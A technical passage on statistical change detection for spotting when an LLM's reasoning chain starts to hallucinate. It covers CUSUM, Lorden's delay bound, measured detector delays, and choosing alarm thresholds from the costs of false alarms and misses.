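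CUSUM assumes that the change is permanent and that the judgments are independent. If the model corrects its mistake, W falls only gradually as the judge passes later steps. Like the two-state filter, CUSUM counts a judge's repeated mistakes as new evidence, so false alarms can be more frequent than the formula for h predicts. Setting h from data is therefore safer. E-valuator's thresholding procedure works for any running score, so one can run CUSUM on sound chains, record the highest W in each, and choose h from those maxima.

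### A bound on the delay

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first optimality result for this problem. In 1971, Lorden showed that CUSUM comes as close as possible to the shortest worst-case average delay when false alarms are very rare. That delay is approximately

ln(mean number of steps between false alarms) / (information per step)

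The information per step is the average amount that one judgment adds to the evidence after the change. For a judge with a flag rate of f before the change and g after it, this is

D = g ln(g/f) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − f))

With g = 0.8 and f = 0.1, D is 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50 = 1.36, so the bound for one false alarm per 100 steps is 4.6/1.36 = 3.4 steps. The table gives results for three judges. On sound 23-step chains, one false alarm per 450 steps means a chain false-alarm rate A of about 5%, and one per 100 steps means about 20%.

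| Flag rate after the change | Flag rate before it | Information per step | Bound at one false alarm per 100 steps | Bound at one per 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.36 | 3.4 steps | 4.5 steps |
| 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 7.1 steps | 9.4 steps |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 12 steps | 16 steps |

The top row would apply to the example judge only if every step after the first mistake were also hallucinated. On Llama's chains, many later steps are sound, so the bound on the delay is about twice as long. Reducing false alarms adds comparatively little delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the time between them. Making them 4.5 times less frequent lengthens the bound by only a third.

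The bound is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare. At one false alarm per 100 steps, a detector can beat it. For example, if the judge's errors are independent and f = 0.1, a rule that raises an alarm after two flags in a row gives one false alarm per 110 sound steps on average. With g = 0.8, the rule takes an average of 2.8 steps to raise the alarm, counting the first hallucinated step. This is less than the 3.4 in the table. The formula is therefore better for comparing judges than for predicting the exact delay on short chains.

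### Measured delays

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, June 2026) measured the delay in tokens instead of reasoning steps. It used 2,700 texts from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the hallucinated passages. For each token, the detectors received 33 signals, such as the probability the model assigned to it. These signals carry an estimated 3.5 units of information per token, so the bound on the delay at one false alarm per 100 tokens is 4.6/3.5 = 1.3 tokens.

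| Detector | Average delay when it catches the hallucination | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector took nine times as long as the bound and missed three quarters of the hallucinations. Hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm came around the end of the passage. If each miss counts as a delay to the end of the text, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

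Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from better scores for single tokens. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees, which can use combinations of signals, cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5. Switching from the trees to a recurrent network, which can also use the order of the tokens, shortened it by a further 1.9, but that difference could be due to chance. These comparisons are imperfect because the detectors caught different shares of hallucinations, and a detector that catches only obvious cases can look faster.

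Some of the catches were probably luck. Itkin counts a first alarm as a catch if it comes at any point after the hallucination begins, even long after it has ended. Suppose a detector raised alarms at random, once per 100 tokens on average, and the hallucination began halfway through a text of average length (126 tokens). The first alarm would come after the hallucination began in 25% of texts, with an average delay of 28 tokens. The linear classifier did about the same. This comparison is rough because real alarms tend to cluster, but it suggests that the shorter delays are better evidence of real detection than the shares of hallucinations caught.

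### Why rescaling the scores doesn't help

Doubling all of a judge's scores does not make alarms come earlier at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose every flag in the CUSUM example added 3.44 instead of 1.72, and every pass subtracted 1.44 instead of 0.72. With the old threshold, alarms would come sooner, but false alarms would be more frequent. Restoring the original false-alarm rate requires doubling the threshold, which puts every alarm back at its original step.

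If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the information per token is

2m²/σ²

where m is half the distance between the average scores of hallucinated and sound tokens, and σ is the spread of the scores on sound tokens. Doubling every score doubles both m and σ, so the result stays the same. The recurrent network's scores carried only 0.78 units of information per token, less than a quarter of the 3.5 in its inputs. Bending the scale to match the labels, which changes more than the size of the scores, raised this only to 0.87.

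Itkin also trained the network to give steadier scores on sound tokens. The spread fell, but the distance between the averages shrank in proportion, so the delay didn't improve. Adding a signal based on five new samples of the model's answer didn't help either. A judge that separates hallucinated from sound text more clearly would shorten the delay. By the formula, increasing the ratio m/σ by 41% would double the information and halve the delay. Calibrating a PRM makes its scores easier to interpret but doesn't make the alarm faster.

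### Choosing a threshold from the costs

For a single decision, the best threshold follows directly from the costs. A detector should raise an alarm if the probability of a hallucination is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this rule to computer security alerts. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The rule requires calibrated probabilities and assumes that the detector must raise an alarm now or never. A live detector can wait for another step, so its threshold should usually be somewhat higher.

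We can compare alarm rules for a live detector by their total penalty. Suppose half of all 23-step chains are sound, and the other half go wrong at step 8 and stay wrong. The judge flags sound steps at a rate of 0.1 and wrong steps at a rate of 0.56, its errors are independent, and an alarm ends the chain. The table shows the results for 100 chains. Alarms before step 8 count as false alarms.

| Alarm after | False alarms | Steps of hallucinated reasoning |
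|---|---|---|
| One flag | 72 | 43 |
| Two flags in a row | 12 | 224 |
| Three flags in a row | 1 | 438 |

If a false alarm does as much harm as 10 steps of hallucinated reasoning, the total harm is equivalent to about 760 such steps when waiting for one flag, 340 for two and 450 for three, so waiting for two is best. One flag is best if a false alarm does less harm than about 3 such steps, and three flags are best if it does more harm than about 20.

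The best rule also depends on how often chains go wrong. If only one chain in ten does, and the penalty for a false alarm is 10 steps, waiting for three flags is best because there are many more sound chains to interrupt. *The More the Better?* (2026) found a similar effect in a financial review task, where a team of AI agents caught more defects than a single agent but also raised more false alarms. Using the team was justified only if missing a defect was harmful enough. The harm required was roughly 10 to 60 times as great when defects were rare, at 1% to 5% of items, as it was at the defect rate in the test documents.

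When the purpose of an alarm is to save computation, Liang and colleagues give a simple condition. Early stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if

share of computation saved > monitoring cost as a share of computation + share of successful runs stopped

A better judge can fail this test because it uses too much computation. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 5 had an AUC of 0.75 as a monitor, the highest in the study. Its alarms saved 16.0% of the computation, but monitoring added 44.9% and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded, so the computation per solved task rose by about a third. A much smaller monitor with an AUC of 0.56 hardly changed the computation per solved task, because its checks used little computation and it never raised an alarm.

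The condition assumes that another run can replace a lost success at the same cost. On the benchmark where the small monitor stopped 27.8% of successful runs, the cost per solved task still fell by 24%. That trade-off would be bad for a user who needs a particular task done and can't switch to another.

Customary false-alarm targets such as 5% may have little to do with whether the alarms are worthwhile. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that interrupt robots when a task seems to be failing. With a 5% target, the real false-alarm rates were about 7%, but the interruptions had a net benefit only at rates below about 1% for one robot model and 0.5% for another.

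In practice, an operator can choose a threshold in four steps:

1. Express the costs of a false alarm, a missed hallucination and each step of delay in the same unit, such as money or minutes of a reviewer's time.
2. Run the complete detector on labelled chains from the intended use.
3. For each possible threshold, add up the costs of the false alarms, misses and delays, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.
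4. Check the result on fresh chains.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. Stopping the model throws away its work, while running a slower, more accurate judge as a second check takes only some extra computation. A detector can therefore use a low threshold for the second check and a higher one for stopping the model. The second judge is most useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.
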